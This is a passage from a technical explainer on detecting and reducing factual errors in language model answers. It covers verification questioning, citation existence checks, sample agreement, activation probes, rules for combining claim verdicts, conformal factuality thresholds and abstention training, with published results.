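2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test its facts.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

In the paper's example, the model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. One of the questions it then generates is "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" It answers "Chicago" and leaves her out of the final list.

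The method relies on models getting a fact right in a short answer after getting it wrong in a long one. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, to list people by profession and birthplace, and only about 17% of the names were right. When they asked about each name separately, about 70% of the answers were right.

Hiding the draft matters because a language model generates each word based on all the text before it. If the draft says that Marlow joined the dye works in 1951, "1951" becomes a more likely answer to "When did she join?", whether or not it is correct. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways of running the third step. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one pass, with the draft still in the prompt. In the two-step version, it answers the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each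 question its own prompt, so that the answers can't influence one another either. For biographies, they also tried adding a separate step that compares each answer with the draft before the rewrite.

| Version | Text in the prompt with a question | Wikidata lists, precision | Wikipedia category lists, precision | Biographies, FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | – | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9% |
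| Joint | Draft and other questions | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8% |
| Two-step | Other questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | – |
| Factored | Nothing else | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7% |
| Factored with comparison | Nothing else | – | – | 71.4% |

Removing the draft helped on every task. Separating the questions from one another made little difference on one kind of list and slightly worsened results on the other.

On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version improved precision but also removed true names. The average number of false names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, a drop of about three-quarters, while the average number of true names fell from 0.59 to 0.38, a drop of more than a third. The tradeoff was better for biographies. The average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3, but at the reported scores, the number of supported facts stayed at roughly nine, while unsupported ones fell from about seven to between three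 and four.

The form of the question matters too. On the category lists, yes/no questions lowered the factored version's precision from 0.22 to 0.19. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained. A question like "Did Marlow join in 1951?" puts the draft's date back into the prompt, which undoes some of the benefit of hiding the draft.

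All of these results are dated, since Llama 65B is far weaker than current models. Newer experiments test parts of the method. When Niwa and colleagues showed the verifier the full answer along with the claim and the deciding passage, the open model LLM-jp-4 called 93% of claims supported, up from 54%, even though the prompt had told it to use the answer only to work out what the claim referred to. Its macro-F1 fell from 0.74 to 0.37, while GPT-5.1's fell only from 0.78 to 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 5's from 0.76 to 0.75. Hiding the draft therefore still seems essential for small models and an easy precaution for large ones. The experiment didn't measure how much the full four-step procedure would improve a current model's answers.

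The method also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. In the 2023 tests, PerplexityAI, which searches the web, was still more accurate about the most obscure people. Later work, such as *Do I Really Know?* (2026), has tried to train the model to check itself.

### Checking that a cited work exists

Some false claims rest on a book, article or court case that does not exist. A public database of court cases involving fabricated or suspect AI content had 2,292 entries by November 2026, according to Hobbs and Hinson. In one American case, a law firm's AI tool produced nine citations, eight of which were fictitious.

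Existence probing tries to catch such inventions by questioning the model. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had six models each suggest 1,000 computer science titles. Even the best model, GPT-4, invented 47% of its titles. The researchers then tried two kinds of question. For the direct kind, they asked the model ten times whether the work exists and scored it by the share of yes answers. For the indirect kind, they asked who wrote the work in three separate conversations and scored it by how much the lists of authors overlapped. Police interview witnesses separately for a similar reason, because people making up a story often disagree on details that real witnesses should agree on.

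They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real title gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For GPT-4, the direct question reached 0.89 and the indirect one 0.88. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and averaging the scores from both kinds of question worked best for every model.

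Direct questions failed mostly on plausible titles, such as a survey of a topic that has no survey. Indirect questions failed when a title suggested an obvious author. GPT-4 invented *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, when asked three times who wrote it, always named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Indirect questions can also cast doubt on a real paper if the model gives the correct title but three different lists of authors.

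When a catalogue or search engine is available, there is little reason to rely on the model's memory to check published works. Agrawal and colleagues searched Bing for each exact title. On a sample of 100 titles, the results matched each of four human experts' judgments at least 99 times. They acknowledge that publication indexes would detect invented references more accurately than questioning the model. A lookup still needs a rule for near matches. Their experts counted a title that lacked only the word "an" as real, but one that lacked its whole subtitle as invented.

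Finding a cited work doesn't show that the claim about it is true. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message from their own company that said a lawyer had argued an appeal he had only written about. The lawyer and the decision both existed, so the sentence would have passed a check that only confirmed their existence.

### Agreement between samples

The comparison of repeated answers extends from titles to any claim. The verifier asks the model for several more biographies of Marlow and looks for the claim in each. If seven of ten new versions say that she joined the dye works in 1951, the claim scores about 0.7. In practice, a small model estimates the probability p that each new version y_j implies the claim c, and the score is the average over m versions:

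score(c) = (1 / m) × Σ p(y_j implies c).

Bouchard and colleagues compared this method with several more complicated ones on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Its AUC was 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on science and geography. A second method collects every distinct claim from all the versions, links each claim to the versions that imply it, and gives higher scores to claims that are more central in the resulting network. It did about equally well, never beating the simple average by more than 0.01. The method that turns each claim into a question did much worse, with AUCs of 0.56 to 0.65. Using more than five extra versions barely improved the results.

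An AUC of 0.75 is enough to make a text more accurate by filtering its claims, but the filter also removes many true ones. About 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were right. When Bouchard and colleagues kept only the half with the highest scores, about 90% were right. Of every 100 claims, the filter kept about 45 true and 5 false ones, and discarded about 27 true and 23 false ones. The scores were better for ranking claims than as probabilities, because most were poorly calibrated.

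Other ways of testing what a model knows are less stable. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods for detecting gaps in a model's knowledge, using multiple-choice questions and open models from 2023 and 2024. Just shuffling the answer options often changed a method's result. Different methods also gave conflicting results. For one model and set of questions, adding a "none of the above" option and asking for the model's confidence gave the same result on only 7% of questions.

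### Errors that the model repeats

Checking whether a model's answers agree can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They count an error as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer and 15 randomly sampled answers are all wrong and all mean the same thing.

Extra samples do little to catch such errors. If a model gives the same wrong date 99% of the time, there is an 86% chance (0.99^15) that 15 samples will all give that date. A verifier that relies on agreement would then give the false date its highest score.

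Tan and colleagues tested semantic entropy, a common agreement check that groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread across the groups. On ordinary errors, where the samples varied, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 across four models and two sets of questions. On self-consistent errors it was between 0.36 and 0.54, usually worse than guessing. This is expected because the samples for these errors all agree by definition, while the samples for some right answers vary.

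Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The models came from the 2024 Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, so the frequencies may differ in newer models. If the pattern holds, agreement checks will catch a smaller share of errors as models get larger.

### Reading the model's activations

A probe looks at the numbers inside the model as it writes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations. For each token, a word or part of a word, the model computes a long list of numbers, h. The simplest probe multiplies them by learned weights w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a probability:

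p = σ(w · h + b).

The score of a name or date is the highest p among its tokens. The model already computes h, so the probe can flag an invented one almost as soon as it appears, without a search or extra samples.

To get training data, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web and label each entity in the text. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and a version that also made small changes to the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy reached 0.71. With the threshold set to flag 10% of real entities, the better probe caught 72% of the invented ones. In a text with 80 real entities and 20 invented ones, it would flag about 14 of the invented entities and eight of the real ones.

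Noisy labels may account for some of the errors. When the researchers planted mistakes in passages from Wikipedia, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities. It also treated entities as invented when the search found too little information, so the probe may learn to flag real but obscure ones. A more basic weakness is that many false claims contain no invented entity, so a probe for invented names may miss them. For example, Marlow and Leeds can both be real even if she never studied there.

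Probes detect self-consistent errors better than agreement checks do, but not as well as they detect inconsistent errors. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, probes trained and tested on the same kind of questions had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors and 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones.

The most useful remedy was adding a second model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore fed the first model's answer to a different model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the two scores. This raised the AUC on self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. A second model with only three billion parameters helped, though larger ones helped more.

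## From claim verdicts to a decision on the whole answer

Once the verifier has judged every claim, the pipeline must decide what to show the user. In the chemist's biography from earlier, the verifier rejected six of the 30 claims, four of them false and two true, and missed two other false ones. What the user sees depends on the rule that turns these verdicts into a decision:

| Rule | What the user sees |
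|---|---|
| Release only if every claim passes | "I don't know" |
| Release if at least 75% of claims pass | All 30 claims, six of them false |
| Delete rejected claims | 24 claims, two of them false |
| Rewrite rejected claims | Up to 30 claims, two of them false, plus any errors from the rewriting |

The second rule releases claims that the verifier has rejected, so it suits a reader who only needs to know whether a text is broadly reliable. A pipeline can also combine rules, for example by deleting rejected claims but withholding the whole answer if more than half of all claims fail, since the writer may then have described the wrong person.

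Rewriting a claim can mean correcting it from the evidence or making it vaguer. If no source confirms that Edith Marlow retired in 1987, the pipeline might change the year to "the 1980s". *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) applies this idea to short factual questions and finds a clear tradeoff between specificity and accuracy.

Some verifiers return "uncertain" as a third verdict. In *CREDENCE* (2026), a text counts as refuted if any of its claims is refuted, as uncertain if none is refuted but at least one is uncertain, and as supported only if every claim is supported.

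Other verifiers give each claim a score p between 0 and 1. The strictest way to combine the scores is to take the lowest, but then one mistake by the verifier settles the matter. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, use the harmonic mean instead,

H = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ),

and count a text as supported if H is above 0.5. This is more lenient toward long answers. If two claims score 0.95 and a third scores 0.05, H is 0.14 and the text fails. If 29 claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, H is 0.59 and the text passes. But if that one claim scored 0.01, H would be 0.23, so a lot depends on how extreme the verifier's scores are.

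Magomere and colleagues ran into this problem when they paired their splitter with a verifier they had not trained it to work with. On answers from Microsoft Copilot that averaged more than 30 claims, macro-F1 fell from 59% to 19%. They blame the length of the answers and the new verifier's very confident scores, which made it reject too many answers.

### How errors compound

Suppose an answer has n claims, of which k are false. Let f be the verifier's false alarm rate and m its miss rate, and assume for now that its errors are independent. If every claim must pass, the chance of release is

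(1 − f)^(n − k) × m^k.

Suppose an answer is accepted only if the verifier passes every claim, and the verifier's errors are independent. If all 30 claims in an answer are true, the probability of acceptance is 0.98^30, or 55%, at a false alarm rate of 2%, and 21% at a rate of 5%. If one of the 30 claims is false and the verifier misses 10% of false claims, the probability of acceptance at the 2% false alarm rate is 0.98^29 × 0.1, or about 5.6%.

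Even a 2% false alarm rate is optimistic, because GauntletScore, which did best on the standard test of verifiers, wrongly rejected about 18% of supported claims there. At that rate, a rule that every claim must pass would release about one flawless answer in 400. To release 90% of flawless answers, the verifier would need a false alarm rate of about 0.35%.

Allowing a few rejections helps flawless answers but also lets through many flawed ones. With the 2% and 10% rates, the results are:

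| Claims that must pass | Flawless answers released | Answers with one false claim released |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 55% | 6% |
| At least 29 | 88% | 59% |
| At least 28 | 98% | 90% |

A share rule cannot distinguish a single false alarm from a single correct rejection. It works better when bad answers contain many false claims, because then their pass rates are well below those of good answers.

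Deletion avoids most of this. It removes an average of 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 true claims from a flawless 30-claim answer, and the user still sees the rest. Suppose half of all answers are flawless and half contain one false claim. The all-must-pass rule releases 30% of answers, and about 9% of those contain the false claim. Deletion releases every answer, and 5% still contain it. Deletion has higher coverage and lower risk because it can remove a false claim without withholding the whole answer.

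When an answer contains many errors, however, a user who needs a text with none would be better off with the all-must-pass rule. With six false claims, that rule releases the answer less than once in a million times, while deletion leaves at least one false claim 47% of the time (1 − 0.9^6). ChatGPT's biographies from 2023, in which only 58% of claims had support, were often this bad. Even a perfect verifier would have withheld most of them under an all-must-pass rule.

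The chance of an error compounds in the same way when a model decides whether to abstain on a whole answer. This is why the 30-claim biography had only a 55% chance of being flawless, even though each claim was 98% likely to be true. A verifier with a 2% false alarm rate needlessly withholds 45% of flawless answers, whereas 45% of the answers from a model that is 98% sure of each claim contain at least one error. Still, across all its answers, that model averages only 0.6 false claims out of 30, so abstaining on whole answers discards a great deal of correct text.

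A model that can choose how much to write can make its whole answer more likely to be correct by including fewer claims. If each claim is still 98% likely to be correct, an answer with ten claims has an 82% chance of containing no errors, and one with five claims has a 90% chance. A model that must be 90% sure of the whole text could therefore write a biography with five claims but not one with ten.

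### When errors are correlated

In practice, a verifier's errors tend to cluster. A search may return pages about another Edith Marlow, and the verifier will then reject many true claims at once. Suppose this happens for 5% of flawless biographies, the verifier rejects 40% of their claims, and it makes no false alarms elsewhere. The average false alarm rate is still 2%, but the all-must-pass rule now releases 95% of flawless biographies instead of 55%.

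Deletion still removes an average of 0.6 true claims per biography, because correlation between errors doesn't change the average. But now one biography in 20 loses about 12 of its 30 claims, and the others lose none.

The release rate for flawless answers could be anywhere from 40% to 98%, depending on how errors are correlated. It is 40% if no two false alarms ever occur in the same answer (1 − 30 × 0.02), and 98% if they always occur together. The same limits apply to the chance that 30 claims, each 98% likely to be true, are all true.

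Correlated misses are more dangerous than independent ones. Suppose that, for the answer with six false claims, the verifier has a 10% chance of missing all six and otherwise misses none. This could happen if the claims and the evidence came from the same unreliable web page, or if the model that made the mistakes also checked them. The all-must-pass rule would then release the answer about 6% of the time, compared with less than once in a million if the misses were independent. Deletion would leave at least one false claim in 10% of cases instead of 47%, but in those cases it would leave all six.

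Most pipelines judge each claim separately. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) instead builds a single probability model of all the claims and retrieved passages. It gives each claim a 50% starting probability of being true and each passage 99%, on the assumption that the source is reliable. A language model then estimates which passages support or contradict which claims, and which passages contradict one another.

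In one example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9, which leaves the claim with a 32% probability of being true. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises this to 59%. Several claims can depend on the same passage, so doubt about that passage affects all of them. This method handles unreliable sources better than separate checks do, but it does not help if every passage repeats the same mistake.

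### Whether splitting helps

Compounding is an argument against splitting a text at all, because every extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of true four-part sentences when it reads each sentence as a whole. If it checks the parts separately and all must pass, its false alarm rate per part has to be below 2.6% for it to wrongly reject fewer true sentences.

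The argument for splitting sentences is that a verifier may overlook a false detail among true ones. *CREDENCE* gives an example from neuroscience in which the evidence supports most of a sentence but contradicts the stated direction of one effect. The verifier accepted the whole sentence but reached the right verdict when it checked its three parts separately.

Experiments differ on which effect is larger. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small specialized verifier, split claims into two to four parts and required every part to pass. Splitting made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller verifiers. *MiniCheck* advises against splitting until it clearly improves accuracy.

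Hu and colleagues looked for the reason by varying the text, the splitter and the verifier. These are some of their results, in balanced accuracy:

| Text and verifier | Unsplit | VeriScore's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
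| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, which averaged only 34 tokens, splitting slightly helped the weak verifier, AlignScore, but only with FActScore's splitter. It hurt the stronger one, MiniCheck, with either splitter. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally benefits weak verifiers and tends to harm strong ones. The results for ChatGPT's longer answers fit this pattern less well. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest verifier, gained two points with VeriScore's splitter, which produced about five claims per answer, and lost more than seven with FActScore's, which produced almost nine.

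Their explanation is a tradeoff. Let A(k) be the verifier's accuracy on text of complexity k. Splitting text of complexity k_o into claims of average complexity k_d brings an ideal gain of

ΔA = A(k_d) − A(k_o),

but each additional claim also adds noise from splitting and retrieval. A strong verifier has less to gain from simpler text, so the noise can outweigh the benefit.

Some of that noise comes from bad splits. Hu and colleagues read cases where splitting had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found the splitting errors described earlier, such as lost context and repetition. They then had a model look for these errors and revise the claims. With FActScore's splitter and GPT-4o-mini, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result without splitting, which suggests that, at least in this case, the errors did more harm than splitting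 itself.

Magomere and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Across six tests, FActScore's prompt produced an average of 22.9 claims per input and a macro-F1 of 65.5%, while their trained splitter produced 8.1 claims and a macro-F1 of 71.8%.

Forcing claims into a fixed form can be worse still. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, tested a splitter that sorts every claim into who, what, when, where, why and how. On short claims from the FEVER benchmark, this reduced the accuracy of the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model from 88.7% to 61.1%. Having the model reconsider its verdict against the full claim raised accuracy to 78.7%. Splitting into ordinary atomic claims gave 93.3%, though with other models and datasets it was sometimes slightly less accurate than not splitting.

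Dey and Collomosse also describe a mistake that no check of individual claims can catch. A different document may support each part of a statement, even though the documents describe different events. If one Edith Marlow studied in Leeds and another worked in Huddersfield, a biography that combines the two facts describes a person who never existed, yet both claims pass. Checking the parts against the full statement can catch some of these errors.

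### Matching the evidence to each claim

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier experiments produced conflicting results partly because they handled evidence differently. They collected 399 complex claims posted on Twitter during five breaking news events, along with news articles from within two days of each event. A language model split the claims into 1,169 sub-claims, their term for atomic claims, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Three PhD students labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified and marked the fewest sentences needed to justify the label.

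The model Qwen3-14B then had to decide whether each original claim was true or false. With the unsplit claim and all its evidence, its macro-F1 was 0.564. In one split condition, the prompt repeated all the evidence after every sub-claim. In the other, it matched each sub-claim with only the sentences that the annotators had marked. Akhter and colleagues also varied whether the prompt included verdicts on the sub-claims, and whether those verdicts came from the annotators or from Qwen:

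| Evidence for each sub-claim | Human verdicts | Qwen's verdicts | No verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence, repeated | 0.587 | 0.434 | 0.581 |
| Matched sentences only | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.549 |

With human verdicts, matched evidence clearly improved on the unsplit claim, while the F1 gain from repeated evidence was not statistically significant. The difference between matched and repeated evidence was much larger with Qwen's own verdicts. Matched evidence still did better than the unsplit claim, but repeated evidence did far worse. Without verdicts, the score with matched evidence fell below 0.564, so matching alone was not enough.

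Akhter and colleagues also tried repeated evidence without verdicts on two other sets of claims. Splitting reduced F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 on one and made no significant difference on the other, a set of COVID-19 claims.

The benefit of matching may be smaller in practice. People chose the matched sentences, even in the condition that used Qwen's verdicts, but a deployed pipeline has to find them itself. All the evidence was also known in advance to be relevant to the original claim.

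The type of error in the sub-claim verdicts also mattered. Besides Qwen, Akhter and colleagues used a smaller graph neural network to label the sub-claims. It did much worse than Qwen, with a macro-F1 of 0.458 against 0.569. But combined with matched evidence, its verdicts gave an F1 of 0.584 on whole claims, almost as high as the 0.596 with Qwen's.

Akhter and colleagues attribute this to the network's more cautious labels. It labelled 35% of sub-claims "unverified", compared with 16% for Qwen. Qwen labelled 24% of sub-claims "false", although only about 9% were, and most of its "false" verdicts were wrong. The paper concludes that an "unverified" label spreads less error than a confident wrong one. This makes sense, since a wrong "false" verdict is a reason to reject the whole claim, while after an "unverified" verdict the decision depends on the other evidence.

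The experiment supports that conclusion only indirectly. It compared two different labellers instead of changing one labeller's wrong verdicts to "unverified", and the network's results varied a lot between runs. The network also caught just 4% of the false sub-claims, so such a cautious network would be a poor choice for a pipeline meant to find errors.

In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham, V and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter model, check numerical claims from the QuanTemp dataset. The model reasoned through each claim ten times, and a second, trained model picked the best attempt. Adding yes/no questions about the parts of a claim lowered macro-F1 from 53.2% to 51.8%. When the researchers took a majority vote over the ten verdicts instead, adding the questions made almost no difference (46.2% without them and 46.4% with them).

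When a claim was split into questions, some of the questions concerned side issues and led the model away from a correct line of reasoning. The model is easily misled even without splitting. For example, one claim put money sent home by Kenyans abroad at over 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source gave that figure and another gave 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same amount, but the model called the evidence conflicting. Most of the loss from splitting was on claims whose correct verdict was "conflicting", which require weighing the parts of the claim together. F1 on these claims fell from 40.3% to 35.2%.

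Splitting therefore seems most useful for long or complicated text, if each claim keeps its meaning and gets its own evidence. When a statement is short, or its parts make sense only together, a capable verifier will often do better checking it whole. Most of these experiments used small or older models. Splitting hurt the performance of stronger verifiers in Hu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that newer models may need it less. But the experiments measured only whether the final verdict on a text was right. A pipeline that deletes or rewrites false claims also has to find them, so it needs some form of splitting even if the overall verdict doesn't improve.

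### Conformal factuality

A pipeline that deletes doubtful claims needs a threshold. If it is too low, false claims remain, and if it is too high, little text does. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, showed how to choose it so that the final text is free of errors with a stated probability. The developer sets α, the acceptable chance that at least one false claim remains, and then follows these steps:

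1. Gather n questions of the kind that the system will meet, and have the model answer them.
2. Split the answers into claims, give each claim a confidence score, and have people judge whether it is true.
3. For each answer, record r, the highest score of any false claim. If there are no false claims, r is the lowest possible score.
4. Sort the n values of r from lowest to highest. The threshold q is the value in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
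5. In every new answer, delete all claims that score q or less.

Suppose nine answers have r values of 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35, 0.42, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.90, and α is 0.2. The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth-smallest value, 0.66. If the highest-scoring false claim in a new answer scores 0.60, the pipeline deletes it and any other false claims, but if it scores 0.70, the pipeline keeps it.

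The guarantee follows from a simple symmetry. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, its r is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. There is therefore an 80% chance that it is in one of the first eight, in which case no false claim remains. In general, if no two values of r are equal,

1 − α ≤ P(no false claim remains) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

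The guarantee doesn't assume that errors within an answer are independent. Each r describes a whole answer, so the threshold accounts for any tendency of false claims to occur together. The confidence scores don't need to be calibrated either. Random scores would give the same guarantee, but the pipeline would have to delete many more true claims.

The guarantee is limited in three ways. An empty answer counts as free of errors, so a pipeline can meet any target by withholding enough claims. The people labelling the claims decide what counts as false. Mohri and Hashimoto, who did the labelling themselves, accepted subjective claims and rejected unverifiable ones. The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the old ones, and in practice they often don't.

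The probability is also an average over all questions. If three-quarters of the questions are about well-known people, a system could meet an 80% target by answering 95% of those correctly and only 35% of the rest. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to subgroups of questions. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts the threshold for each question, so harder questions can have stricter thresholds.

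The result also depends on which questions happen to be labelled. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers for each task and repeatedly split them at random, using half to set the threshold and half to test it. The results were very close to the target on average, but they varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A developer who labels only 25 answers and aims for 80% could easily end up with 70% or 90%.

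How much text must be deleted depends on how reliable the original answers are. Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4, now several generations old, and scored each claim by how often it appeared in five other answers to the same question. Only about a quarter of its biographies were free of false claims. Raising that share to about 80% required deleting roughly half of all claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, where about three-quarters of answers were already correct, a gain of about 15 percentage points required deleting a quarter of the claims. On mathematics problems, a similar gain required deleting about a tenth.

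Filtering can leave an answer with little detail. GPT-4's biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore described his career as a historian, his party and his campaign to unite Bessarabia with Romania. After filtering, it said only that he was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who was born in 1848 and died in 1933.

Mohri and Hashimoto found that requiring only a certain share of the remaining claims to be true saves little more text than requiring all of them to be true. Better confidence scores matter more because they let the pipeline remove false claims while losing fewer true ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), which examines systems that write from retrieved documents, also treats the quality of these scores as critical.

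The same tradeoff appears in systems that search several times before answering. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies the method to answers that draw on a chain of searches, and *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) applies it to agents that decide what to look up and when to stop. In the agent tests, stricter targets left fewer answers with any claims, but a larger share of those answers were fully supported. The threshold acts only on the finished text, so it can't make the agent search again for missing evidence.

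Deleting claims one at a time can also leave gaps in the reasoning. If a pipeline removes the second step of a proof, the third may be true but no longer follow from the steps that remain. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) samples from the model's possible answers whose claims score highly enough overall, instead of deleting claims from a finished answer, and allows the system to abstain. In its tests, this method met the target and produced more useful text than deletion, especially when the claims depended heavily on one another.

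## Training a model to answer or abstain

A claim-checking pipeline leaves the model unchanged, so it keeps guessing and the verifier has to catch the guesses. Abstention training changes the model's weights so that the model itself declines to answer. In supervised training, the developer shows the model which questions to decline. In reinforcement learning, the model tries each question several times, and a reward makes the better attempts more likely. Most published experiments use questions with an answer key, such as "When did Edith Marlow retire?", because a program or another model can grade the answers easily.

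### Supervised training on the model's own mistakes

The first step is to find out which questions the model gets wrong. A developer can't just collect hard questions, because which ones are hard depends on the model. For example, a model can easily give the year Marlow retired if her obituary was in its training data, but has no real chance otherwise.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, introduced a simple way of doing this:

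1. Ask the model every question in a training set once.
2. Compare its answers with the answer key. Questions it got right go into a "certain" set and the others into an "uncertain" set.
3. Write out each question with its correct answer, followed by a prompt asking whether the model is sure. Add "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
4. Fine-tune the model to predict the answers and these statements of confidence.
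5. In use, let the model answer, ask it whether it is sure, and withhold the answers it is unsure about.

A variant replaces the correct answer in the uncertain set with an expression of uncertainty, so that the model learns to decline outright.

Sampling one answer per question gives noisy labels. A question that the model gets right 30% of the time has a 30% chance of ending up in the certain set. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a version of R-Tuning that samples 256 answers per question and labels the question "I don't know" only if all of them are wrong. A question that the model gets right just 1% of the time still has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer, in which case the model learns to answer it. Neither rule uses the threshold that the penalty for errors implies. A developer who wanted a threshold of 85% could instead label a question as known only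 if at least 85% of the samples are right.

R-Tuning also has a version that finds the questions a model is uncertain about without using an answer key. The model answers each question ten times, and the developer computes the entropy of the answers, which is 0 when all ten agree and highest when all ten differ. The developer then labels the half of the questions with the highest entropy "I am unsure". This generally worked better than checking one answer against a key, but the cutoff is arbitrary because half of the questions count as uncertain however much the model knows.

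The original R-Tuning results are old and come from models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues ranked answers by confidence and measured average precision, which is high when right answers rank above wrong ones. On multiple-choice exam questions, LLaMA-13B's average precision was 51.9% with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.9% with R-Tuning. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it rose only from 24.2% to 25.0%.

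Ordinary fine-tuning is a poor baseline because it can teach a model to guess. If the reference answer is a date that the model could not have learned before, fine-tuning still trains it to give a date. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on reference answers and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, its share of wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 71.1% and its accuracy fell from 40.1% to 28.9%.

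R-Tuning's labels can also go out of date, because they describe the model at the moment of sampling. After more training, the model may know the missing fact, reason better or have a search tool, but the old label still trains it to decline. It may also have forgotten a fact that was labeled as known. The developer can sample again after each stage of training, but with 256 answers per question this soon takes a lot of compute.

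The developer also has little control over how cautious the model becomes. After R-Tuning, with no documents to consult, Llama-3.1-8B answered 65% of the same CRAG questions and Qwen2.5-7B answered only 36%.

### Rewarding three outcomes

Reinforcement learning avoids stale labels because the model keeps producing new attempts as it changes. For each question, the model samples a group of responses, and a grader marks each one as right, wrong or an abstention. The training algorithm then calculates each response's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. It changes the weights to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

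If a right answer scores +1 and anything else scores −1, the model learns nothing from a group of one wrong answer and one "I don't know", since both score −1. TruthRL scores the abstention 0, which puts it above the group's average of −0.5. Training on groups with no right answers therefore makes abstaining more likely, while training on groups where most of the answers are right makes it less likely.

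Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with retrieved documents in the prompt, with these results:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% | 49% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning, +1 or −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

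TruthRL more than halved the share of wrong answers and still answered more questions correctly than the untrained model. But training with the two-way reward also lowered risk, to 40%, with almost no abstaining, so part of TruthRL's gain probably comes from better answers.

Without the documents, TruthRL cut Llama's wrong answers from 44.5% to 16.3%, while accuracy fell from 40.1% to 38.7%. The hardest test was MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts in sequence. The trained model got 8.2% of MuSiQue questions right and 16.0% wrong without documents, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

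Wei and colleagues also tried combining TruthRL with labels from the 256 samples, giving +1 for abstaining on any question the model had failed every time. On CRAG this lowered the net score, right answers minus wrong ones, from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels, which stay the same as the model learns.

They tested different rewards for abstaining as well. With +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for abstaining, answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The three rewards they tried therefore correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%:

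| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
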